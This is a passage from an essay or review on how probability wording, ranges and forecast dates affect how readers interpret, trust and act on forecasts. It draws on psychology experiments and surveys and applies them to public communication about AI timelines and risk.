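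Researchers call this the extremity effect. In *How much will the sea level rise?*, Juanchich and Sirota describe an experiment in which participants also estimated the probability of the outcome they had picked. Those who picked an outcome with a frequency of zero gave it about a 20% chance. They knew roughly what probability the word stood for, but still used it for an outcome that had never occurred.

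Juanchich and Sirota used projections of sea-level rise instead of batteries to test whether people would take more care with a serious subject. Across four experiments, 59% of the predictions people made in words were about extreme outcomes. Participants' beliefs about climate change did not predict whether they chose extreme outcomes.

The participants weren't exactly wrong, since "unlikely" is a fair word for a battery outlasting every other battery in the sample. But when a forecaster uses the same word for a 20% chance, a reader used to hearing it about things that never happen may conclude that AI will not surpass humans by 2027 and that there is nothing to prepare for. Scott Alexander suspected that many people treat any chance below 50% as a "no", and the extremity effect suggests that the word "unlikely" makes this easier.

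People favor extreme outcomes in fewer situations than the early experiments suggested. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) let 114 British adults choose both the probability phrase and the outcome. Only about 15% of the usable answers were about extreme outcomes, and most people chose the middle of the range. The preference for extremes therefore seems tied to particular words, such as "unlikely" and "possible", rather than to prediction in general, so a forecaster can avoid it by using other words.

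Adding a percentage after the word "unlikely" may not change how readers interpret it. *'Unlikely' Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About 'Unlikely (20% Chance)' Outcomes?* reports that people given both still took the phrase to refer to outcomes at the high end of the range, or even beyond it. *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) compared the two orders and recommended putting the number first. Readers probably settle on a meaning when they reach the first expression and pay less attention to the second. "AI has a 20% chance of surpassing humans by 2027, which makes it unlikely" should therefore work better than "AI is unlikely (20%) to surpass humans by 2027".

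This finding need not conflict with that of Wintle and colleagues, whose readers did much better with numbers in brackets after the word. Those readers had to say what probability the author meant and could take the answer from the brackets, whereas Jenkins and colleagues asked which outcomes the phrase brought to mind. A reader can correctly report that a forecaster said 20% and still picture an outcome that never happens.

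### Phrases that point towards or away from the event

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead people to opposite decisions. People take both "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" to mean a chance of about 30–35%. Teigen describes an experiment in which participants advised a patient who was considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help.

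Psychologists call a phrase directionally positive if it draws attention to an event happening, and directionally negative if it draws attention to the event not happening. "A chance", "possible" and "a small probability" are directionally positive, while "unlikely", "doubtful" and "uncertain" are directionally negative. Directionality does not depend on whether the event is good or bad. "A high risk of death" is directionally positive because it makes people think about dying.

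The usual test is to ask people to continue a sentence with "because". When told there is "a chance" that a tennis player will win, people explain that she is strong and skilful. When told it is "uncertain", they mention her opponent's skill. Someone who reads "there is some possibility that AI will surpass humans by 2027" will probably think first about how quickly AI has been improving, while someone who reads "it is doubtful that AI will surpass humans by 2027" will probably think first about what might delay it.

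Numerical probabilities are more ambiguous than verbal ones. A third group in the migraine experiment saw only a numerical probability, and 58% recommended the treatment. In another study, about half the reasons people gave after reading about a 30% chance of success were reasons to expect success. When the outcome was bad, most of the reasons were for expecting it to happen, even at lower percentages. "A 20% chance of an AI catastrophe" may therefore make readers think more about the catastrophe than about the 80% chance of avoiding it, though less reliably than "a risk of catastrophe" would.

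A forecaster can also influence how readers take a probability by stating it as a lower or an upper bound. People who heard that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size mostly explained why it would melt, while those who heard that the chance was "under 50%" mostly explained why the melting would slow down. Someone who gives AI a 40% chance of surpassing humans by some date could truthfully use either phrase.

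Speakers choose between positive and negative phrases partly according to whether their estimate has risen or fallen. They tend to call an event "probable" if its chance has risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" if it has fallen from 90% to 60%. Two forecasters who now give the same probability for short AI timelines could therefore describe it in opposite ways if one used to expect AI sooner and the other later. Listeners who don't know the forecasters' earlier views may think they disagree.

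The IPCC's official terms for low probabilities are all negative. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared negative terms with positive ones that express similar chances, such as "a small probability". Participants associated the negative terms more strongly with extreme outcomes and thought those terms were backed by less evidence. The researchers also warn that negative terms can make scientists seem to disagree more than they do.

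People who want to present early AI as a minority chance may call it "unlikely" because the word sounds careful, and find that readers take the forecast less seriously. In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich says that a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise is "not something communities can afford to ignore", and that calling it "unlikely" may make the public less willing to support action. The phrase "a small probability" avoids some of these problems, but it is still vague, and many readers would not think of 20% as small.

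### "Can", "could" and "may"

Speakers who avoid "unlikely" often use "could" instead, which causes the opposite problem by making improbable outcomes sound probable. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, asked people to write natural sentences about a chart of laptop battery life, using either "will" or "can". Participants wrote that a battery will last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but can last 3.5 hours, the longest time on the chart. In a further experiment, people took statements about what can happen to describe probable outcomes. Teigen and Filkuková call this a communication paradox, because speakers use "can" for outcomes that are extreme and therefore quite improbable.

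"Possible" works in much the same way. In the first experiment in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013), between 73% and 77% of participants completed "it is possible" with the highest value available. When a speaker called a three-hour battery life "possible", a separate group of 43 students took this to mean a chance of about 53%. In a climate study, participants described a sea-level rise of 45 cm as possible, although it appeared in only 10% of the projections they had seen. The same participants then estimated its chance at 50%.

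The idea that people silently add "up to" does not explain why their probability estimates are so high. Most participants who completed "it is possible" did choose that modifier when the experimenters offered it, and if listeners added it too, nobody would be misled. But Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen later tested how people interpret predictions, and found that only a minority took the stated value as the upper or lower end of a range. Those who did gave no higher probabilities than anyone else.

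The date of AI's arrival also has a range of possible values, so people can misunderstand "AI could surpass humans by 2027" in the same way. The speaker may have chosen 2027 because it is near the early end of the range, while the listener may hear something close to even odds. People can misread the Defense One headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year" the same way.

Speakers choose which extreme to mention based on their audience. In one experiment, participants talking to someone who wanted to let a flat mentioned the highest rent the owner could ask for, but when they talked to someone looking for a flat, most mentioned the lowest. Similarly, someone who wants to warn the public will naturally say that AI could arrive by 2027, while someone who wants to calm the public could say just as truthfully that AI could take until 2050, even if they have the same forecast.

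The misunderstanding also occurs with serious subjects. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments with graphs and statements about global warming and sea-level rise. People used "can" for the highest values, whatever their probability, but believed that outcomes described with "can" had a substantial chance of happening. "Could", "may" and "possible" had similar effects, in both Norwegian and English. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkukova and Teigen) found that people thought side effects that a product "can" have were more common than its intended benefits.

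If an AI scenario calls an early date "plausible", readers may take it as a forecast. Writers of scenarios often use the word to mean that a story is worth considering, without saying how probable it is. But participants in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) interpreted "plausible" and "probable" similarly, and readers of AI scenarios could do the same.

### How the severity of an outcome changes its apparent probability

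People may read a higher probability into a phrase when the outcome is worse, which is called the severity effect. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, studied it with medical predictions, including ones about warts, an ulcer and skin cancer. They found that the numbers people attached to a phrase depended on how severe and how common the condition seemed. Neither factor explained all the differences.

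The effects of severity and frequency are hard to separate because the worst conditions are often rare. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, varied how bad an event's consequences were while keeping the event equally common. People still took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the consequences were worse.

One explanation is politeness. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may call it "possibly" malignant to soften the news. Teigen notes that patients often recognise such understatements. A patient who raises the estimate to correct for tact will be right if the doctor was softening the news, but too pessimistic if the doctor meant "possibly". Readers of AI warnings may lower the estimate instead, since many of them suspect campaigners and companies of exaggerating.

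For AI, the two factors in Weber and Hilton's study also have opposite effects. Human extinction is as severe as an outcome can be, which should make people read a higher probability into "a possibility of extinction". But it has never happened, so readers who judge by how common such events are would read a lower probability into the phrase.

Context affects how likely an event seems even when its probability is given as a number. *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, by Windschitl and Weber, reports experiments in which participants read experts' numerical forecasts and then rated how certain the events seemed on scales without numbers. Their ratings still changed with the context, possibly because some events matched their setting better than others, much as the description of Linda matched a feminist better than a bank teller. A 20% chance of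 AI surpassing humans may feel much larger to someone who has just watched an AI system do their job than to someone who has just watched one make a foolish mistake.

### Probability neglect

Unlike the severity effect, which concerns the probability people infer, probability neglect occurs when people know the probability but their response to the danger hardly depends on it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in a 2002 article, *Probability Neglect*, which argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on the worst case and largely ignore its probability. In a small survey, he asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The tenfold difference in risk affected their answers less when he described the cancer in gruesome detail.

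In the best-known experiment, reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imagined loss. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the loss was a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so people would pay less than 50% more to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

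If people respond to AI in this way, frightened readers would demand nearly the same precautions at a 2% chance of early arrival as at a 60% chance. Describing early arrival as likely rather than improbable would then matter mainly to readers who aren't frightened.

But the evidence for this emotional explanation is weaker than its fame suggests. In another part of their paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee offered people an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most preferred the money when they were certain to get the prize they chose, but the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of participants, did not find this reversal.

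That project repeated the kiss experiment but not the shock experiment. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) raise a different objection in *Valuing Money and Things*, and it does apply to the shock experiment. People can multiply $20 by 1%, but they have no obvious way to multiply a shock by 1%. They may therefore give less weight to probability whenever the outcome isn't money, whether or not it frightens them. This account also suggests that readers might respond weakly to the difference between a 10% and a 40% chance of humans losing control of the world. If so, frightening them less would not solve the problem, but giving them something to compare the loss with might.

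### A chance of winning and a share of the vote

Apart from weather forecasts, election forecasts are perhaps the probabilities the public sees most often. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed Americans election forecasts that gave a candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. People were more certain of the result when they saw the chance of winning, and some confused the two figures.

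A candidate's expected vote share and chance of winning can be very different even when they come from the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote, and the error in such forecasts has a standard deviation of 2 points. The candidate loses only if the result is more than one standard deviation below the forecast, so the chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who mistakes 84% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide, although the forecast is for a close race. The same reader will assume the opponent is beaten, although the opponent is expected to get 48% of the vote and has a 16% chance of winning.

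Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which voting cost money, and found that people voted less when one side looked much more likely to win. A forecast can therefore discourage people from trying to influence the outcome it describes. The same could happen with AI if people hear that advanced AI has only a 20% chance of arriving soon and stop paying attention.

Readers could also confuse a chance with a share in forecasts about AI. "There is a 30% chance that AI will automate all office work by 2030" is easy to misremember as a forecast that AI will automate 30% of office work. A government would prepare very differently for a moderate change that is sure to come than for a world that will probably stay much as it is but may change completely. The phrase "30% of experts expect" has a third meaning, and journalists who have confused a forecaster's mode with a median could confuse these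 too.

A wide range of dates, even an honest one, can hide the years the forecaster is most worried about. Teigen reports that people often seem to think all the outcomes in an uncertainty interval are equally likely. The invented forecast in the first section gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving between 2026 and 2045. A reader who spreads that evenly over the 20 years would give each year 4%, but the forecaster put the chance for 2027 at 26%.

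### Errors in both directions

Readers do not always underestimate small chances of disaster, so a forecaster cannot reliably correct for their errors by using stronger language. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues report that people who learn the odds from experience usually choose as if rare events were less probable than they are, but usually overestimate the probability of extreme ones. An AI catastrophe would be extreme, and many people also think it improbable. But nobody has learned its odds from experience, so it is hard to say which tendency would be stronger.

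It is easier to predict, at least roughly, how readers will take a forecast from its wording. The table applies the experiments' results to a forecaster who puts the chance at 20%.

| Wording | How readers may take it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is unlikely to surpass humans by 2027" | They think of reasons why it won't happen, and may dismiss it | Too low |
| "Unlikely (20%)" | They can repeat the number but may still picture something that never happens | Too low |
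| "A 20% chance (unlikely)" | They meet the number first | Smaller, usually too low |
| "A 20% chance" | They think about it happening, but differ on whether to act | Either way |
| "We can't rule out" | Almost any probability fits | Either way |
| "A plausible scenario" | They may hear "probable" | Too high |
| "AI could surpass humans by 2027" | They may hear roughly even odds | Too high |

These errors do not cancel out across an audience. Suppose half the readers of a warning of a 20% chance round it down to zero and the other half take it to be 40%. A survey would find an average estimate of 20%, and the forecaster might conclude that the warning had worked. But the first half would reject a precaution worth taking at any chance above 5%, and the second half would support one worth taking only above 30%. Replacing "unlikely" with "could" to raise the first group's estimate might make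 the second group overestimate the chance even more.

None of these experiments used a forecast about AI. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, describe how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists as an under-researched question, even for the food risks that the European Food Safety Authority deals with. The battery and sea-level experiments also gave people a chart with the frequency of every outcome, so the researchers could measure exactly how far an answer was from the truth, but no such chart exists for AI. A reader who takes "could" to mean 50% has misunderstood a forecaster whose estimate is 20%, but that reader's figure is close to what some other forecasters believe.

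## Whether nearer or more certain dates win attention, trust and support

The argument for leading with an early date depends on people responding more strongly to a near threat than to a distant one. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with forecasts about AI and jobs, and the date made very little difference.

### An experiment with three dates

Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text about experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another read 2030 and another 2060. The fourth, a control group, received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's,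 rated their worry about job loss, and said whether they supported policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for these policies, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences. Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from UC Merced, where Menon teaches.

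Neither account gives effect sizes, so interpreting the null result requires estimating how large an effect the experiment could have detected. If the groups were equal, each had 610 people. For a policy that half the public supports, comparing two groups of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points, but would usually miss a difference of 3. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that nearer dates have no large effect on support, but it could have missed a 3-point effect, which might still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

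The result fits a larger body of earlier research, cited by Menon and Zhang, in which making people feel closer to a risk did not necessarily increase their support for policies to reduce it. Zhang's 2022 paper *No Rage Against the Machines* also reports, in its subtitle, that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences.

### Whether 2060 was simply easier to believe

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This is plausible, since in March 2024 the start of 2026 was only 21 months away, and a reader who could not imagine AI replacing nurses by then might have dismissed the whole text.

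The participants' own forecasts offer some support for this. Reading a date did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses, so few readers of the 2026 text can have accepted that date. The experiment therefore suggests that a short text will not persuade many people that AI is close, but it can't show whether people who really believed AI was close would want different policies.

But the experiment did not test how credible participants found the forecasts, and 2060 is a strange date to worry about, since someone who was 40 in 2024 will be 76 by then and probably retired. The result may also be due to chance. If each of three texts has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result when it has no real effect, the chance that at least one does is up to 14%. According to UC Merced's article, people who read the near dates were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the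 distant one, which is a different comparison from the one with the control group. The simplest reading is that a forecast from experts made people slightly more concerned, whatever year it named.

If the paper is right about credibility, though, an implausibly early date may lose some readers as soon as they see it. The argument over the title *AI 2027* mostly overlooked this disadvantage. Yudkowsky worried about credibility being lost later, when 2027 came. The disadvantage should shrink as AI improves, since a reader who has watched an AI agent do a day's work may find 2030 much easier to believe than a reader in 2024 did.

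### How far the result reaches

Menon and Zhang's texts were about losing jobs, and people might respond differently to a date for losing control of AI. The texts also gave a year but no probability, such as a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2026, so the experiment didn't test whether a speaker should call early arrival likely or merely possible.

Surveys also do little to test whether near dates attract attention, because participants read whatever the researchers give them. *AI 2027* had to attract its readers, and a near date could help with that even if it persuades nobody. A few paragraphs in a survey are also a poor substitute for a long story, and a sample of ordinary adults includes few people as influential as Vance.

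Public opinion has also moved since 2024. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and seven in ten thought it would reduce the number of jobs. The same texts might now have a larger effect because people find the dates more believable, or a smaller one because less of the content is new to them.

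### When the public already expects advanced AI

An early date adds little for someone who already expects advanced AI within a few years. Surveys disagree about how many such people there are, partly because they ask about different things. The American figures below come from GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* and Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The Swedish ones are from Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*

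| Who answered | What the survey asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2018 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% chance by 2026 |
| Americans, 2023 | "Artificial general intelligence", undefined | Median of 2 years away |
| Americans, 2023 | "Artificial superintelligence", undefined | Median of 5 years away |
| Swedes, 2024 | Machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% within 10 years, 72% never |
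| Swedes, 2024 | Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% within 10 years, 66% never |
| Americans, 2025 | AI as good as skilled experts at a wide range of tasks | 49% within 2 years |
| Americans, 2025 | AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 49% within 5 years |

Americans may expect AI far sooner than Swedes do, but the survey questions would produce a gap even if they didn't. Doing "all types of jobs" is a very high standard, and similar wording pushed the median forecast back to 2116 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

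The Swedish survey also asked first whether AI "will" or "will not" lead to such machines, and only people who chose "will" could give a date. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would presumably choose "will not", and Fors Connolly and colleagues would count that person under "never". The 72% may therefore include many people who think early arrival is possible but less likely than not. The survey may also overrepresent people interested in the subject, since only a quarter of those invited took part.

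The 2025 American poll probably erred in the other direction. The pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that respondents first read a description of each kind of AI saying that several large companies were working on it or intended to build it. The answers ranged from "already exists" to "never", so the 49% who expected expert-level AI within two years may include people who thought it already existed. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

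Respondents read that many researchers believed superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected such a quick transition. As in Menon and Zhang's experiment, most people did not adopt the experts' timeline after being told about it.

The public sometimes expects AI milestones later than forecasters do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's median year for one milestone was 2037, compared with 2028 for superforecasters.

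Expecting AI soon may not create much political pressure. Sentience Institute argued that if people expect AGI or superintelligence within five years, policymakers should expect more support for AI legislation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which draws on the same series of surveys, offers some support for this. It found that between 2021 and 2023 Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner and grew more supportive of banning related technologies. But ChatGPT came out during that period and could easily have caused both changes. In 2018, Americans had also given even odds to high-level machine intelligence arriving within eight years, and few politicians paid attention to the subject then.

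Support for strict policies is already high, which leaves less room for a date to raise it. In the 2025 poll, 73% of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Some of that support depends on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. If everyone had answered consistently, opposition could not have exceeded 29%.

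Fear of AI's effects on jobs is common outside the United States too. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action. Yet AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. Campaigners seem to lack people who care enough about AI to act or change their vote, and measuring only support for a policy will not show whether giving an early date makes people care that much.

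### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

People who give a wide range of dates worry instead that the public will take uncertainty for incompetence. The best evidence on this comes from experiments with statistics on other subjects. In one experiment from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a figure about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

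On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was small enough to be due to chance. Across all four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the vague sentence reduced it slightly.

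The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about the labour market answered questions. Some versions of the article gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and one added "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less.

In another of their experiments, trust fell when an article said unemployment had dropped "by between 17,000 and 215,000", but not significantly when it gave the central figure of 116,000 with the same range in brackets. Someone forecasting AGI might therefore lose less trust by writing "around 2030 (range 2027 to 2045)" than "between 2027 and 2045". Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not lower trust either, but it also did not make readers see the number as less certain.

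These were facts about the present, which somebody could in principle find out. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) extended the work to forecasts during the coronavirus pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told some of their 2,309 British participants that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 had no significant effect on trust in the forecast or its authors. A vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the forecast, but not in its authors. The same team also tested a figure about the present in a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, where adding a range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale.

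However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw future coronavirus deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Their own studies also never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. Forecasters should give a range because it is accurate, without expecting it to make people trust them more.

AI forecasts are also much less certain than anything in these experiments. The range for coronavirus deaths ran from 37% below the central forecast to 83% above it. The upper end of Ord's 80% interval is a century away, more than eight times as far off as his median. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range barely affected trust, but readers might well decide that a forecaster whose range covers a century knows nothing. The experiments also used official statistics and scientific estimates, which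 people may trust more than warnings from a campaigner. Even a range that doesn't reduce trust may reduce attention, since uncertain climate forecasts attract less of it online.

### What other tests of AI warnings have changed

Researchers have tested many other warnings about AI, but mostly varied what the warnings were about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, did worst in every demographic group.

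The messages that did well were about harms people can already see, such as losing a job. These harms are nearer than extinction, but they are also more familiar and easier to believe, so we can't tell from this comparison whether nearness or subject made the difference. Menon and Zhang changed only the date, with little effect. The subject of a warning therefore probably matters more than its date.

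Campaigners can still talk about catastrophe if they lead up to it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August that tested messages on AI risk. The consultancy recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then emerging ones such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and ending with future catastrophes. It reports that this order worked with liberal and conservative men and women. The advice is useful, but small focus groups cannot show how much following it would change national opinion.

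Three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested some people's worry that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, and found that it does not.

A warning can also change people's views without depending on a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. However, these people had chosen to attend, and their median estimate was already 50% before the talk. The second survey came right after the event, there was no control group, and Soares co-wrote both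 the book and the study.

Even the newest work does not specify when advances in AI might arrive. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with a planned 1,500 participants. Some would watch a video about technology replacing human labour, and others would watch one about technology making workers more productive.

No published experiment appears to vary both the date of an AI forecast and its stated probability, so nobody knows whether "a 60% chance by 2027" wins more support than "a 20% chance by 2027", or whether either does better than the same chance by 2040. Researchers could test this with four short texts, one for each combination of date and probability. With 610 readers per text, they could expect to detect differences of about 8 points between any two texts, as in Menon and Zhang's study. Detecting differences of 4 points would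 take four times as many readers, nearly 10,000 in all, which is still fewer than Kerr and colleagues recruited for their study of a single coronavirus statistic.

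## What forecasters lose when they turn out wrong

Forecasters can be wrong about short AI timelines in two ways. They can call early arrival likely and then see the date pass without it, or call it unlikely and then see it happen. Weather forecasters call the first error a false alarm and the second a miss. A false alarm may lead people to ignore the next warning, while a miss leaves them unprepared for the event.

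A single outcome cannot show that a forecaster was wrong to give an event a 20% chance, whether or not the event happens. But people judge forecasters by single outcomes anyway, and how harshly they judge depends partly on how the forecast was worded.

### When the unlikely event happens

Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, asked 291 people to imagine a volcanic eruption. A volcanologist forecast the chance that lava would flow 3.5 kilometres, far enough to reach the capital city. One group read that this was "unlikely" and another that it had a "20% likelihood". Two more groups read both expressions, in opposite orders. Participants rated how knowledgeable the volcanologist seemed and how much they trusted the information to be complete and unbiased. Then they learned that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 kilometres, and rated the volcanologist again.

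The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, but lost most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20% likelihood". Saying "unlikely (20% likelihood)" still lost the volcanologist significantly more credibility than giving the number alone. The wording had made no reliable difference to credibility before participants knew the outcome, so a forecaster who tests a message on the public in advance could easily conclude that "unlikely" is harmless.

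Jenkins and colleagues think the negative directionality of "unlikely" is to blame. The word focuses people on the event not happening, so the event seems to contradict the forecast if it occurs. If they are right, a phrase such as "a chance" should protect a forecaster about as well as a number does. They did not test such a phrase, and they accept that numbers may instead help by making people reason more carefully.

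Their next two experiments, with 243 and 246 people, replaced the volcano with a forest fire or a flood. Forecasters who said "unlikely" again kept the least credibility, and those who said "10–30% likelihood" kept as much as those who said "20%". Narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference. An earlier experiment by other researchers, about a terrorist attack, found that forecasters were blamed less for a wrong forecast if they had given a range rather than a single figure. The results differ on whether a range helps, but neither gives forecasters a reason to leave one out.

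People's decisions changed less than their opinion of the expert. The experimenters asked participants to imagine that two years had passed and the volcanologist had made the same forecast again. On a scale from 1 (the city should definitely evacuate) to 5 (it definitely should not), the average answer moved toward evacuation, from 2.67 to 2.06. In the fire and flood experiments, people offered to pay more for home insurance after the disaster than before it. The forecast's wording had no clear overall effect on any of these decisions.

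So the miss damaged trust in the forecaster but, if anything, made people more cautious about the hazard. That caution is useful to a town that faces another eruption. It may be less useful with AI, because a government that is unprepared for transformative AI may not get a second chance to use what it has learned.

### Four forecasts and two outcomes

The volcano, fire and flood experiments covered only one kind of error. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), the same three researchers had also studied "likely" events that failed to occur. In those cases, forecasters who gave a number had no advantage over those who used a word. The researchers had not studied forecasters who turned out right.

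Another research team filled this gap by asking 258 Canadians and Americans to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said a substantial rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants then read that they had acted on the forecast, buying the shares if a rise was probable and not buying them if it wasn't. The more probable outcome followed in half the cases, which made eight conditions.

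The researchers combined ratings of the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness and share of the credit or blame into one credibility score. It averaged 6.97 after accurate forecasts and 3.92 after inaccurate ones. A forecast counted as accurate whenever the more probable outcome occurred.

When the improbable rise in the shares happened, the adviser who had said "20%" kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely", by a large margin of 0.96 standard deviations. When the rise did not happen, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was more credible by 0.80 standard deviations. The outcome affected the credibility of the adviser who had said "20%" much less than that of the others. The advisers who had said "likely" and "70%" did not differ significantly in credibility, whether the shares rose or fell.

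A second experiment, with 601 people and chances of 25% and 75%, found the same pattern. Accurate forecasts again scored about three points higher than inaccurate ones. The number's advantage after a wrong forecast was 0.80 standard deviations, and the advantage of "unlikely" after a correct one was 0.46.

This experiment also helps to explain the pattern. Participants thought that "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that "25%" did the reverse. The adviser had not recommended anything, but people inferred advice from the word and judged the adviser by whether that advice would have made them money. The researchers also scored each forecast by how far it was from the outcome, so a 25% forecast was off by 75 points if the event happened and by 25 if it did not. Once they had allowed for how the inferred advice turned out, this score barely predicted how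 credible people found the adviser.

The table applies these results to claims about AI.

| What the speaker said | If AI surpasses humans by 2027 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely by 2027" | Large loss of credibility | Clear credit |
| "A 20% chance by 2027" | Smaller loss | Less credit |
| "Likely by 2027" | Clear credit | Large loss of credibility |
| "A 70% chance by 2027" | About the same as "likely" | About the same as "likely" |

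Forecasters who think AI will probably arrive early therefore can't expect that giving a numerical probability will reduce what they lose if the date passes. Giving a number has more benefit for those who put the chance below half, but only if AI does arrive early.

This creates an awkward incentive to be vague. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the chance at 20% and cares only about reputation. Saying "unlikely" instead of "20%" gains the forecaster 0.80 standard deviations of credibility in the 80% of cases where AI does not arrive, and loses 0.96 in the other 20%. The average gain is about 0.45. With the second experiment's figures, for a 25% chance, it is about 0.15. These rough calculations suggest that forecasters can gain credibility on average by using the vaguer word. They lose credibility only if AI arrives early, which is when the public would most need forecasters it trusts.

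A stock tip also differs greatly from a warning of catastrophe. A rise in the share price was good news, and the unlucky participants only missed a profit. They had a simple choice and knew within a year whether they had chosen well. People who hear that AI is "unlikely" to surpass humans by 2027 may infer no particular advice, or may infer that they need not prepare, and being wrong about that would be much more serious than missing a profit.

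Part of the pattern does hold for disasters. Jenkins and colleagues found the same advantage for numbers with lava, fire and floods. It is still untested whether people give a forecaster credit for calling a disaster "unlikely" when it then doesn't happen, and they may barely notice. All these participants also read about imaginary experts, so they had no prior trust to lose.

### What false alarms do to real warnings

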